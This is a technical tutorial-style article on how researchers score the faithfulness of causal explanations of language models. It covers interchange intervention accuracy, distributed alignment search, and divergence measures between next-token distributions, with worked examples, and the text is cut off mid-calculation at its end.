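# Faithfulness of causal explanations of language models: measuring how well a simplified model predicts the next-token distribution

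## Causal models, interventions and what "faithful" means

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out which algorithm a trained neural network uses to do a task. The algorithm comes from training rather than from a programmer, but researchers can measure every weight (a number fixed by training) and every activation (a number the network computes for a given input) exactly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers therefore already have all the low-level causal facts about a network, but nobody can understand the network just by looking at them.

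Researchers want to explain a network's behavior as a short procedure, such as finding one piece of information, using it to look up another, and outputting the result. Such a procedure may fit the network's outputs without describing how the network computes them. To test it, researchers write it as a small causal model, make the same internal change in the small model and in the network, and compare the resulting predictions. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the network actually computes its output. Papers try to measure it with faithfulness scores, often given as percentages.

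### From tokens to a next-token distribution

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities make up the next-token distribution.

Most language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how transformers work in a form that suits interpretability. The network first turns each token into a vector, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that is still a common test subject. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 small), and each layer reads it and adds something to it. The vector at a token position is therefore always the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This running sum is called the residual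 stream.

Each layer has two parts. The attention heads move information between positions: a head reads from the residual stream at one token and writes to the residual stream at another, always from earlier tokens to later ones. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. By the last layer, the vector at the final token can thus hold information from anywhere in the text. The network multiplies this vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one raw score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

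$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Layers pass information to each other only through the residual stream. For example, if a researcher overwrites the vector at one position after layer 20, everything that later layers get from that position comes from the new vector. This makes the residual stream a convenient place to intervene.

### A causal model of one question

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses the example "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" To answer "Ann", a network has to keep track of which name goes with which food. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this the binding problem. The pairing of Ann with pie holds only in this text, so the network cannot have learned it in training and must represent it in its activations.

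One hypothesis is that the network works by position: it finds out which group the question is about, then fetches the name from that group. A causal model makes this precise. It consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from the others. The input variables here are the names and foods in their order, plus the food in the question. The output variable is a name. In between sits an intermediate variable $P$, with these rules:

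- $P$ := the position of the group that contains the queried food;
- output := the name in group $P$.

For the text above, $P = 2$ and the output is Ann. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that any program can be written in this form. The network can be too, with its activations as the variables and its weights supplying the rules. Having both in the same form lets us compare their internal workings.

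An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves all the other rules unchanged. For example, setting $P$ to 1 makes the model output Pete, even though the question is still about pie.

In an interchange intervention, the fixed value comes from a second input, called the counterfactual input. The input being run is called the original input (some papers call the original the "base" and the counterfactual the "source"). For example, on the counterfactual input "Tim loves tea, Joe loves ale. Who loves tea?", the causal model computes $P = 1$ and outputs Tim. When the causal model is then run on the original input with $P$ held at 1, it outputs Pete, the name in group 1 of the original text.

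The matching experiment on the network needs one more ingredient, an alignment map, which states what part of the network's activations corresponds to $P$. Suppose the hypothesis places $P$ in the residual stream at the last token, after some middle layer. The researcher then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the network on the counterfactual input and save the last-token vector at that layer.
2. Run the network on the original input up to the same layer.
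3. Overwrite the last-token vector with the saved one, leaving all other positions as they are.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and read off the next-token distribution.

If the hypothesis is right, Pete should now be the most probable name. If the network still outputs Ann, the vector at that layer did not affect the answer. If it outputs Tim, the lookup was already complete and the vector contained the answer. Pete would support the hypothesis because that name does not occur in the counterfactual text, so the copied vector cannot have contained it. Later layers must have retrieved it from the original text, using something in the vector that represents "first group".

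Real networks behave like this on short texts. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one of them believes a container holds. In their example, the original answer is coffee and the counterfactual answer is tea. When they copied the last-token vector at any layer from 34 to 52, the output changed to beer, the other drink in the original story and the answer to neither question. When they copied it at layers beyond 56, the output was tea in all 80 cases. The last-token vector therefore holds a pointer at one depth and the answer itself a few layers later, so a hypothesis that specifies the wrong layer fails even if its algorithm is correct. When the list of groups gets longer, position alone no longer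 explains retrieval, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues add two further mechanisms.

### Exact causal abstraction

A single successful intervention proves little. The hypothesis that the network implements the causal model concerns every intervention that the alignment map covers, and Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, state the requirement in one line:

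$$\tau\big(\mathcal{M}_{i}(b)\big) = \mathcal{M}^{*}_{\omega(i)}\big(\delta(b)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the network, $\mathcal{M}^{*}$ the causal model, $b$ an input and $i$ an intervention on the network. Three maps translate from the network to the causal model: $\delta$ translates inputs, $\omega$ translates interventions, and $\tau$ translates the complete state that results. On the left, we intervene on the network and then translate the result, while on the right we translate first and then intervene on the causal model. If the two results are always equal, the causal model is an exact abstraction of the network.

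In the example, $\delta$ turns a string of tokens into an ordered list of names and foods plus a question. The intervention $i$ replaces the last-token vector with the one from the counterfactual run, and $\omega(i)$ is the instruction "set $P$ to 1". The map $\tau$ maps the vector to a value of $P$ and the network's output to a name, for instance by taking the most probable token. The causal model is a simplification because most of the network's activations have no counterpart in it, and $\tau$ discards them.

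*Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, formalises the usual way for $\tau$ to assign a value of $P$ to a vector of several hundred numbers. If the network produces the vector on some input, $\tau$ assigns it the value of $P$ that the causal model computes on the same input. A vector that no input produces has no assigned value, which is a reason to copy vectors from real runs instead of inventing them. This construction fails if two inputs lead to the same vector but the causal model assigns them different values of $P$. In that case, the causal model is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

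Exactness is a demanding standard. Geiger and colleagues built by hand a small network that meets it on the task of judging whether two pairs of shapes are both matched or both mismatched. With three shapes and four positions, the task has 81 inputs. These give 6,561 ordered pairs of an original and a counterfactual input, and 531,441 combinations when two variables take their values from two different counterfactual inputs. A language model has too many pairs to test them all, and trained networks rarely match the causal model perfectly on the pairs that researchers sample, so practical work relies on graded scores.

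### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers were confusing two qualities of an explanation: plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They gave the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about how the program reached its prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

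An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the answers with sensible-looking highlights and rejecting the rest, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had done. They conclude that measures of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality, because a person who could recognise the right explanation would already understand the model. Plausible explanations may still tend to be more faithful in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility, as rated by GPT-4o, and a faithfulness score based on replacing activations, though the sample was small and the paper advises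 caution. Even with such a correlation, a particular convincing explanation could still be false.

It is better to test whether the explanation predicts the network's outputs on ordinary inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this practice to an assumption behind much of the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They list the assumption without defending it, and simple arithmetic shows that it is false.

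Suppose a network adds three numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$. One causal model of it computes $x + y$, stores the result in $P$, and then adds $z$. Another computes $y + z$, stores that in $P$, and then adds $x$. Both give the correct sum for every input, so their outputs on ordinary inputs can't distinguish them. Now suppose the original input is $(1, 2, 3)$ and the counterfactual input is $(4, 5, 7)$. An interchange intervention runs each model on the original input but replaces $P$ with its value from the counterfactual input. In the first model, that value is 9, and the output is $9 + 3 = 12$. In the second, it is 12, and the output is $12 + 1 = 13$. A causal model can therefore predict the network's output on every ordinary input and still fail to predict it under interventions. A model that predicts the output under all interchange interventions does also predict it on ordinary inputs, because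 an interchange between two identical inputs changes nothing.

The choice of numbers matters because an intervention can only separate hypotheses that predict different results. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method with the inputs $(1, 2, 3)$ and $(4, 5, 6)$, for which both algorithms give 12. The two algorithms agree whenever $x$ and $z$ change by the same amount from one input to the other, which happens in about 7% of pairs if each number is drawn uniformly from the integers 1 to 10.

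Pîslar and colleagues ran the experiment on GPT-2 small, which they trained until it added three numbers without error. Its answers were therefore equally compatible with every order of addition. Under interventions on the middle layers, the causal model that adds the first two numbers first matched the network more often than those that start with another pair, but still only part of the time.

A causal model that seems obviously right can match a network on every input and still disagree with it when we intervene on a neuron. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tiny network that computes "$a$ and $b$" for two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons take the values $0.45a + 0.05b$ and $0.05a + 0.5b$, and the network outputs "true" if these add up to more than 1. It is correct on all four input pairs. In the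 natural causal model, the first neuron stands for $a$ and the second for $b$. But each neuron also depends slightly on the other input, which ordinary runs don't reveal. Suppose we run the network on $(1, 1)$ but replace the first neuron's value with its value from $(1, 0)$. The causal model still outputs "true", because $a$ is 1 in both pairs, but the network's neurons now add up to $0.45 + 0.55 = 1$, so it outputs "false". The causal model and the network agree on 26 of the 32 possible interchanges, or 81.25%.

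### The indirect object task

Much of the work on measuring faithfulness uses one sentence pattern as its test case: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next token should be "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed that GPT-2 small collects the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They attributed these steps to a circuit of 26 attention heads. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that does the task.

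*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task, reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of its prompts right. Across 100,000 sentences of their own, Wang and colleagues found that the network gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two logits was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. But the correct name received a probability of only 49% on average. About half of the probability went to other tokens, and comparing only the two names ignores nearly all of that half.

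## Turning agreement into a score

Since exact abstraction almost never holds for a trained network, researchers score how close the match is. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues show that such a score depends on three choices:

- a similarity function $\text{Sim}$, which compares the two models' states after one intervention;
- an intervention distribution $\mathbb{P}$, the rule for drawing the interventions to test;
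- a statistic $\mathbb{S}$, such as the mean, which turns many comparisons into one number.

Together they give the score

$$\mathbb{S}_{(b,i)\sim\mathbb{P}}\Big[\text{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathcal{M}_{i}(b)),\ \mathcal{M}^{*}_{\omega(i)}(\delta(b))\big)\Big]$$

We use $\text{Sim}$ to measure how similar the two sides of the equation for exact abstraction are, instead of requiring them to be equal. If the score is above a cutoff $\eta$, the causal model counts as an $\eta$-approximate abstraction of the network. The theory doesn't specify the cutoff or the three choices. Geiger and colleagues think the right metric depends on the use, since for safety reasons we may need a perfectly faithful interpretation for some inputs, while others matter less.

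Their example shows how much the choices matter. The full model adds two whole numbers, and the simplified model handles only multiples of ten, so $\tau$ rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 17 + 25, the full model gives 42, which rounds to 40, but the simplified model adds 10 and 20 and gets 30. The results differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more. This happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the mean error is 4.5.

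Other choices give different scores for the same two models. An earlier proposal by Beckers and colleagues uses the maximum distance, which is 10 here, instead of an average. If $\text{Sim}$ records only whether the results are equal, the mean is 55%. If $\mathbb{P}$ draws only numbers ending in 0 to 4, the last digits never add up to ten, so the two models match perfectly.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

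The most common score of this kind is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. Its similarity function is 1 if the two models give the same output and 0 otherwise, its interventions are interchange interventions, and its statistic is the mean. Write $y(b \leftarrow c)$ for the network's output on the original input $b$ after an internal value has come from the counterfactual input $c$, and $y^{*}(b \leftarrow c)$ for the causal model's output after the matching intervention. Over $n$ sampled pairs,

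$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[\,y(b_k \leftarrow c_k) = y^{*}(b_k \leftarrow c_k)\,\big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. If every counterfactual input is identical to its original input, IIA reduces to the share of ordinary inputs on which the two models agree. For a language model, "output" usually means the most probable token, so a target token with a probability of 40% can count exactly as much as one with 99%. Scores that compare full next-token distributions keep that difference.

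We can compute an IIA by hand for a tiny network from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Like the tiny network in the previous section, it computes "$a$ and $b$" with two neurons, but its weights are different:

$$h_1 = 0.94a - 0.34b, \qquad h_2 = 0.34a + 0.94b$$

The coefficients are the cosine and sine of 20°. The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is more than 1.8, which happens only for the input $(1, 1)$. Suppose we hypothesize that $h_1$ stands for $a$. We take $(0, 1)$ as the original input, keep its $h_2$ of 0.94, and copy $h_1$ from each of the four possible inputs in turn.

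| Counterfactual input | Copied $h_1$ | $h_1 + h_2$ | Network | Causal model | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.94 | false | false | yes |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.60 | false | false | yes |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 1.88 | true | true | yes |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.54 | false | true | no |

The IIA is 3/4, or 75%. In the last row, the copied value also contains the counterfactual input's $b$, which puts the sum below the threshold.

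This is the only failure among all 16 pairs of inputs, so the IIA over all pairs is 15/16, or 94%. If the intervention distribution never draws $(0, 1)$ as the original input, the IIA is 100%. Chance agreement can also raise the score. The causal model outputs "true" for only four of the 16 pairs, so a network that always output "false" would reach 75% without computing anything.

Papers also differ in how they combine several variables. The hypothesis that $h_2$ stands for $b$ also fails on one pair, but a different one. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) averages the IIA over variables, which would give 94% here. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) defines IIA as the share of pairs on which the two models agree for every variable, which would give 14/16, or 88%.

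### Finding the part of the network to swap

The failure in the table shows that $h_1$ is not a clean copy of $a$, but the network may still hold $a$ somewhere else. Consider two new quantities, which are the old ones seen in a coordinate system rotated by 20°:

$$r_1 = 0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2, \qquad r_2 = -0.34h_1 + 0.94h_2$$

Substituting the formulas for $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives $r_1 = a$ and $r_2 = b$. We repeat the failed intervention, but copy $r_1$ instead of $h_1$. The counterfactual input $(1, 1)$ supplies $r_1 = 1$, and the original input $(0, 1)$ keeps $r_2 = 1$. Converting back to neurons gives 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true". With this alignment, the IIA is 100% on all pairs. The lower score came from treating single neurons as the natural units.

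The language model experiments in the previous section copied the whole residual stream vector at one token position. But one vector usually holds several pieces of information, and copying it moves all of them together. Researchers therefore often swap only a subspace, meaning the part of the vector that lies along a few chosen directions. If the columns of a matrix $R$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, the new vector is

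$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{\top}h_c - R^{\top}h_o)$$

where $h_o$ is the vector on the original input and $h_c$ the vector on the counterfactual input. Along the $k$ directions $h$ matches $h_c$, and everywhere else it matches $h_o$. In the toy network, $R$ would be the single column $(0.94, 0.34)$.

Nobody can guess such directions in a space of several thousand dimensions. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn them. A researcher chooses a variable of the causal model, a location in the network and a number of dimensions $k$, and then repeats these steps:

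1. Draw an original and a counterfactual input, and run the interchange intervention on the causal model. Its output is the target.
2. Swap the current subspace in the network and read off the probability $p$ of the target.
3. Adjust the directions slightly to reduce the loss, $-\log p$.

The network's weights and the causal model stay fixed throughout, so only the alignment map changes.

The paper's main test was the task from the previous section in which a network compares two pairs of objects. In a small network trained on this task, DAS found subspaces for the two intermediate variables, "first pair equal" and "second pair equal", with an IIA of 100%. The best alignment from a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 60%, with chance at about 50%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) credits Wu and colleagues (2023) with extending the method to large language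 models.

A full search is slow because DAS must run separately for each candidate location. Chang and colleagues first compare the effects of interventions on many locations at once, then run DAS only on the promising ones. On multiple-choice questions with Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, this cut the running time about twentyfold with similar accuracy. DAS searches only linear subspaces. Non-linear alignment maps can make more explanations fit, but a high score is then weaker evidence for any one of them.

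### Why held-out pairs are necessary

DAS maximises a quantity close to IIA, the score that papers later report as evidence. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) describe this kind of training loss as a differentiable relaxation of IIA. The search can't use a count of matching outputs, because the count doesn't change when the directions move by a tiny amount. It uses the probability of the target instead, which does change, and raising that probability usually raises the count too. A high IIA on the training pairs is therefore partly a sign that the search worked.

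The IIAs in the original DAS paper, including the 100% above, come from training data, and each is the best of three runs. As a control, Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to randomly initialised networks, which perform the matching task at chance. The search could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They read the experiment as a check that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. It also shows that a wide layer gives the search more accidental structure to exploit, which matters for language models because their layers are wide.

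The remedy is to compute the reported IIA on pairs not used in the search. Chang and colleagues use separate sets to fit the alignment, choose its settings (such as the number of locations), and compute the final score.

### Base-10 addition in Llama

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used DAS to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" Earlier research found that language models represent the months as points on a circle, so Llama might reach February by moving six steps around it. It might instead add 6 and 8 and convert the sum, 14, into February.

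They looked for three variables in the residual stream at the last token: the input concept (August), the offset (six) and the output concept (February). They tested each one separately. If the original input is "one month after July" and the counterfactual input is "three months after January", swapping in the counterfactual's offset should give October (three months after July), and swapping in its input concept should give February (one month after January). For each of four tasks, they drew 4,096 pairs from prompts that Llama answers correctly, trained on 3,584 and held out 512. At layer 18, the best subspaces for the input concept and the offset come from just before the MLP, and the best for the output concept from just after it. These subspaces had the following IIAs on the held-out pairs.

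| Task | Input concept | Offset | Output concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Just after the MLP, the IIA for the input month drops by about 80 points. Feucht and colleagues conclude that this MLP combines the two inputs into the answer. Plain addition fits the pattern less well, and they suggest that the two numbers are already partly combined before the MLP.

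A high IIA on the held-out test pairs doesn't show that the subspace works for new questions, because these pairs are mostly new combinations of questions that DAS has already seen. Llama answers only about 188 of the 288 month questions correctly, so each of those questions appears in dozens of training pairs. The researchers also used the IIA on the test pairs to choose the number of dimensions, up to 8 or 16 depending on the task. This probably inflates the scores only slightly because there were so few options, but using a separate set to choose would have avoided the problem.

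We can't tell from the IIA of 85.2% for the output month whether Llama moves around a circle or computes a sum, because both hypotheses predict the same month when we copy the result from one month question to another. To separate them, Feucht and colleagues copied the result from month questions into addition prompts such as "$a + b =$". If Llama computes 14 as an intermediate step for "six months after August", it should now answer 14. In over 60% of cases Llama output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, and it never output a month. In the other direction, copying from "6 + 8 =" into a month question should produce February. Llama gave the predicted answer in this direction at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. These percentages are lower than those in the table, but they are much better evidence for addition, because the circle hypothesis doesn't predict these answers.

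### What IIA ignores

The Llama case illustrates a general objection. Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA depends on the causal model only through its output under each intervention. Any two causal models that give the same outputs on the tested interventions therefore get the same IIA, even if their other variables, rules and graphs differ.

This observation led to a method that needs no causal model. Suppose a multiple-choice question labels its options X, C, P and A, and the second is correct, while in the counterfactual question the fourth is correct. If a subspace holds the position of the correct option, replacing its value with the one from the counterfactual question should change the network's answer from C to A. A researcher can state this prediction by listing the possible answers and specifying that the position comes from the counterfactual question, without giving an algorithm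 for finding the correct option. On MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods, subspaces trained this way performed on par with those trained on outputs from a full causal model, given the same amount of data and training. A high IIA for one variable is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the proposed algorithm is right.

This mattered in the original DAS paper, where Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs from it in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A causal model with a variable for "the first word entails the second" reached an IIA of 100%. But they could then split the subspace matched to this variable almost perfectly into one part for each word, with IIAs of 97% to 98%. So BERT had stored the two words there and had not yet reduced them to the entailment relation that the variable's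 name suggests. When they ran the same check on the network for matching pairs, the IIA stayed at chance, which supports the claim that this network represents equality.

Researchers can reduce the problem by intervening on more of the causal model's variables, since each adds predictions that can fail. The general definition also allows a similarity function that compares complete states instead of outputs. An IIA below 100% may mean that the network follows the causal model on only some inputs, which is why Pîslar and colleagues combine several causal models.

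Chang and colleagues note that a high IIA supports the correspondence on the pairs tested but does not by itself establish exact abstraction. If 512 independently drawn pairs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. That bound applies only to pairs drawn in the same way, not to other kinds of input. Even testing every possible pair would not be enough for the strictest definitions, which also cover internal states that no input produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) therefore treats agreement under interchange interventions as a separate, weaker relation, which it calls interchange abstraction.

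## Comparing two next-token distributions

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) uses only the most probable token from the network and from the causal model. If the causal model predicts probabilities for several tokens, we can instead compare the probabilities that the two models assign to each token. Let $p$ be the network's next-token distribution after an intervention, and $q$ the distribution that the causal model predicts after the matching intervention. Standard measures of how close $p$ and $q$ are can disagree about which of two explanations is better.

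Suppose, for example, that there are only three possible tokens, and the network gives them the probabilities (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). Explanation A predicts (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), which has the right top token but is far too confident. Explanation B predicts (0.36, 0.39, 0.25), which puts the wrong token slightly ahead, although every probability is within four percentage points of the network's.

### Top token and logit difference

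Top-token agreement, which IIA averages, gives explanation A full marks and explanation B none, because the size of the lead makes no difference.

The logit difference compares two chosen tokens, such as the two names in the indirect object task. The softmax divides both exponentials by the same sum, so the difference depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$z_a - z_b = \ln\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}$$

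The logit difference between two tokens can be any number, and it is 0 when the tokens are equally probable. We test an explanation by checking how close its logit difference is to the network's.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue that logit differences suit transformers because the residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs. Each component's output therefore changes the logit difference by roughly the same amount, regardless of what the other components add. Its effect on a token's probability depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to the token's logit raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 99% only to 99.9%. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when measures disagree.

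The logit difference also captures partial effects. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) measures the fraction by which an intervention shrinks the logit difference between the two names, and argues that this reflects success better than the share of predictions that flip. If an intervention cuts the difference from 3.5 to 0.5, it removes 86% of the difference but counts as a failure under the second measure, because the top name stays the same.

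The choice of metric can change what researchers conclude about a network. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) examined how GPT-2 XL recalls facts and calculated a ratio of how strongly the effect of an intervention concentrates on the last token of the subject's name. The ratio was 4.33 when measured with probabilities and 1.22 when measured with logit differences, for the same interventions.

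The logit difference ignores all other tokens, so it is the same for a network that gives "Mary" 49% and "John" 1.4% as for one that gives them 3.5% and 0.1%. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that the difference can grow because the wrong answer has become less probable, even if the right one becomes no more probable. An intervention that only damages the network can have this effect if the wrong answer was probable to begin with.

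### Total variation

The simplest measure that uses every token adds up the differences:

$$\text{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t |p(t) - q(t)|$$

*DISCO* (2025), a paper on more efficient ways to evaluate models, uses this definition. Total variation runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. It is the share of probability we would have to move between tokens to turn $q$ into $p$. This share is 58% for explanation A and 4% for explanation B.

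Total variation counts only absolute differences. Predicting 50% for a token to which the network assigns 51% adds as much to the sum as predicting 0% for a token to which it assigns 1%. The second error is more serious if we use the explanation to predict what the network might do, because it rules out something that happens about once in a hundred draws.

### KL divergence

KL divergence uses ratios of probabilities, so it treats those two errors very differently. It takes its name from Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, who generalised Claude Shannon's definition of information. For next-token distributions it is

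$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

In words, we draw tokens from the network's distribution, work out how many times more probable each one is under $p$ than under $q$, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

The value of a KL divergence depends on the base of the logarithm, which papers do not always give. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) trains a system to explain classifiers of images and text, partly by reducing the KL divergence between two models' outputs after an interchange intervention. In its worked example, the outputs are (0.56, 0.24, 0.20) and (0.36, 0.33, 0.31), and the divergence is given as 0.0361, which fits base-10 logarithms. The more usual natural logarithms give 0.083, and base 2 gives 0.120.

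If $q(t)$ is 0 for any token that the network might output, the ratio $p(t)/q(t)$ is infinite, and so is the whole sum. A softmax never produces an exact zero, but many causal models do. The positional model from the first section outputs one name, in effect giving every other token a probability of zero. Its KL divergence from a language model is infinite whether the network gives that name a probability of 51% or 99.9%.

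Researchers can avoid an infinite divergence by giving every token a small minimum probability in $q$, but the score then depends on the minimum they choose. Suppose the network gives 10% to a token that the explanation excludes. With a minimum of one in a million, this token adds 1.7 bits to the divergence, and with one in a trillion it adds 3.7 bits.

If an explanation already gives every token some probability, setting a minimum probability raises the divergence only slightly, if at all. We could raise every logit that is more than $B$ below the largest to exactly $B$ below it. With $K$ possible tokens, each then has a probability of at least $e^{-B}/K$, and a bound in *Learning to Infer* (2026) implies that the divergence rises by at most $Ke^{-B}$. For 20 tokens and $B = 10$, that is less than 0.001 nats.

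KL divergence also changes if we swap the two distributions. Suppose the network assigns probability 1/2 each to Ann and Joe, and the explanation assigns probability 1 to Ann. $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is infinite because the explanation assigns Joe zero probability. But $D(q\,\|\,p)$ is 1 bit, because it averages over tokens drawn from the explanation, which are always Ann. $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is therefore large for overconfident explanations, whereas $D(q\,\|\,p)$ is largest for explanations that spread probability over tokens to which the network assigns almost none.

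The order in which the two distributions are compared can change which explanation scores better. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two crude predictions, one uniform and one with nearly all the probability on a single answer. In one setting, the uniform prediction scored better with the network's distribution first (2.71 against 6.41) and worse with the order reversed (7.57 against 3.41).

### Jensen–Shannon divergence and similarity

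Lin (1991), in *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*, proposed measures that stay finite when one distribution has zeros. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares $p$ and $q$ with their midpoint $m$ instead of with each other:

$$m = \frac{p+q}{2}, \qquad \text{JSD}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}D(p\,\|\,m) + \frac{1}{2}D(q\,\|\,m)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays the same if $p$ and $q$ are swapped. Their midpoint $m$ gives each token at least half the probability that $p$ gives it, so the ratio $p(t)/m(t)$ is never more than 2, and the same is true of $q$. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence therefore lies between 0 and 1. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves that it reaches its maximum only if no token has nonzero probability under both distributions.

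Jensen–Shannon similarity (JSS) is $1 - \text{JSD}$. Its range depends on the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, the divergence is at most about 0.69, so the similarity is at least about 0.31.

Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between the network and the explanation, draws one token from the chosen distribution and shows us only the token. The divergence is the average number of bits of information we get from the token about how the coin landed. With a JSS of 0.95, that average is only 0.05 bits.

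A bounded score barely distinguishes large errors from enormous ones. In the following table, the network gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, and the explanation gives the second token less and less.

| Explanation's probability for the second token | $D(p\,\|\,q)$ in bits | JSS |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 2.3 | 0.72 |
| 0.01% | 5.6 | 0.69 |
| 0.0001% | 9.0 | 0.69 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.69 |

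The JSS has almost stopped changing by the third row. An explanation that excludes half of what the network does still scores 0.69, and one that assigns that half a probability of 1 in 10,000 scores no better.

Asiaee deliberately caps KL divergence at a maximum because his statistical guarantees require bounded scores. He argues that this is often acceptable because extreme values can come from interventions that put the network into states it would never reach normally. But extreme values may also occur where the explanation is most wrong, which is a reason to check where they come from.

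### How the measures rank two explanations

These are the scores for explanations A and B from the beginning of the section. The logit difference is between the first two tokens, and it is 0.13 for the network.

| Measure | A: (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | B: (0.36, 0.39, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Same top token? | yes | no |
| Logit difference | 4.58 | −0.08 |
| Total variation | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| $D(p\,\|\,q)$ in bits | 2.44 | 0.006 |
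| $D(q\,\|\,p)$ in bits | 1.17 | 0.006 |
| JSS | 0.66 | 0.998 |

A scores better on top-token agreement, but B scores better on all the other measures. For a claim about which answer the network gives when it always outputs its most probable token, B is wrong in this case. For a claim about how the network distributes probability among possible next tokens, B is nearly perfect and A is badly off.

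Heimersheim and Nanda expect the choice of measure to matter less when researchers are confirming a hypothesis than when they are exploring, since all measures should agree on whether the hypothesis is right. The measures do agree when the explanation is close to the network. Asiaee compared a network that classifies handwritten digits with a reduced version of it. When each internal unit had at most a 20% chance of being swapped, three measures gave scores between 0.94 and 0.99, with no detectable difference between them. When the chance was 50%, the score was 0.674 for agreement on the answer and 0.578 for the cut-off KL divergence. The measures therefore diverged when the explanation was poor, which is also when a researcher might be tempted to pick the most flattering one.

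### What a JSS of 0.95 permits

It is easy to read a JSS of 0.95 as "the explanation predicts 95% of tokens correctly". But suppose the network gives two tokens 90% and 10%, and the explanation predicts 70% and 30%. The midpoint is (0.8, 0.2), and

$$D(p\,\|\,m) = 0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.053$$

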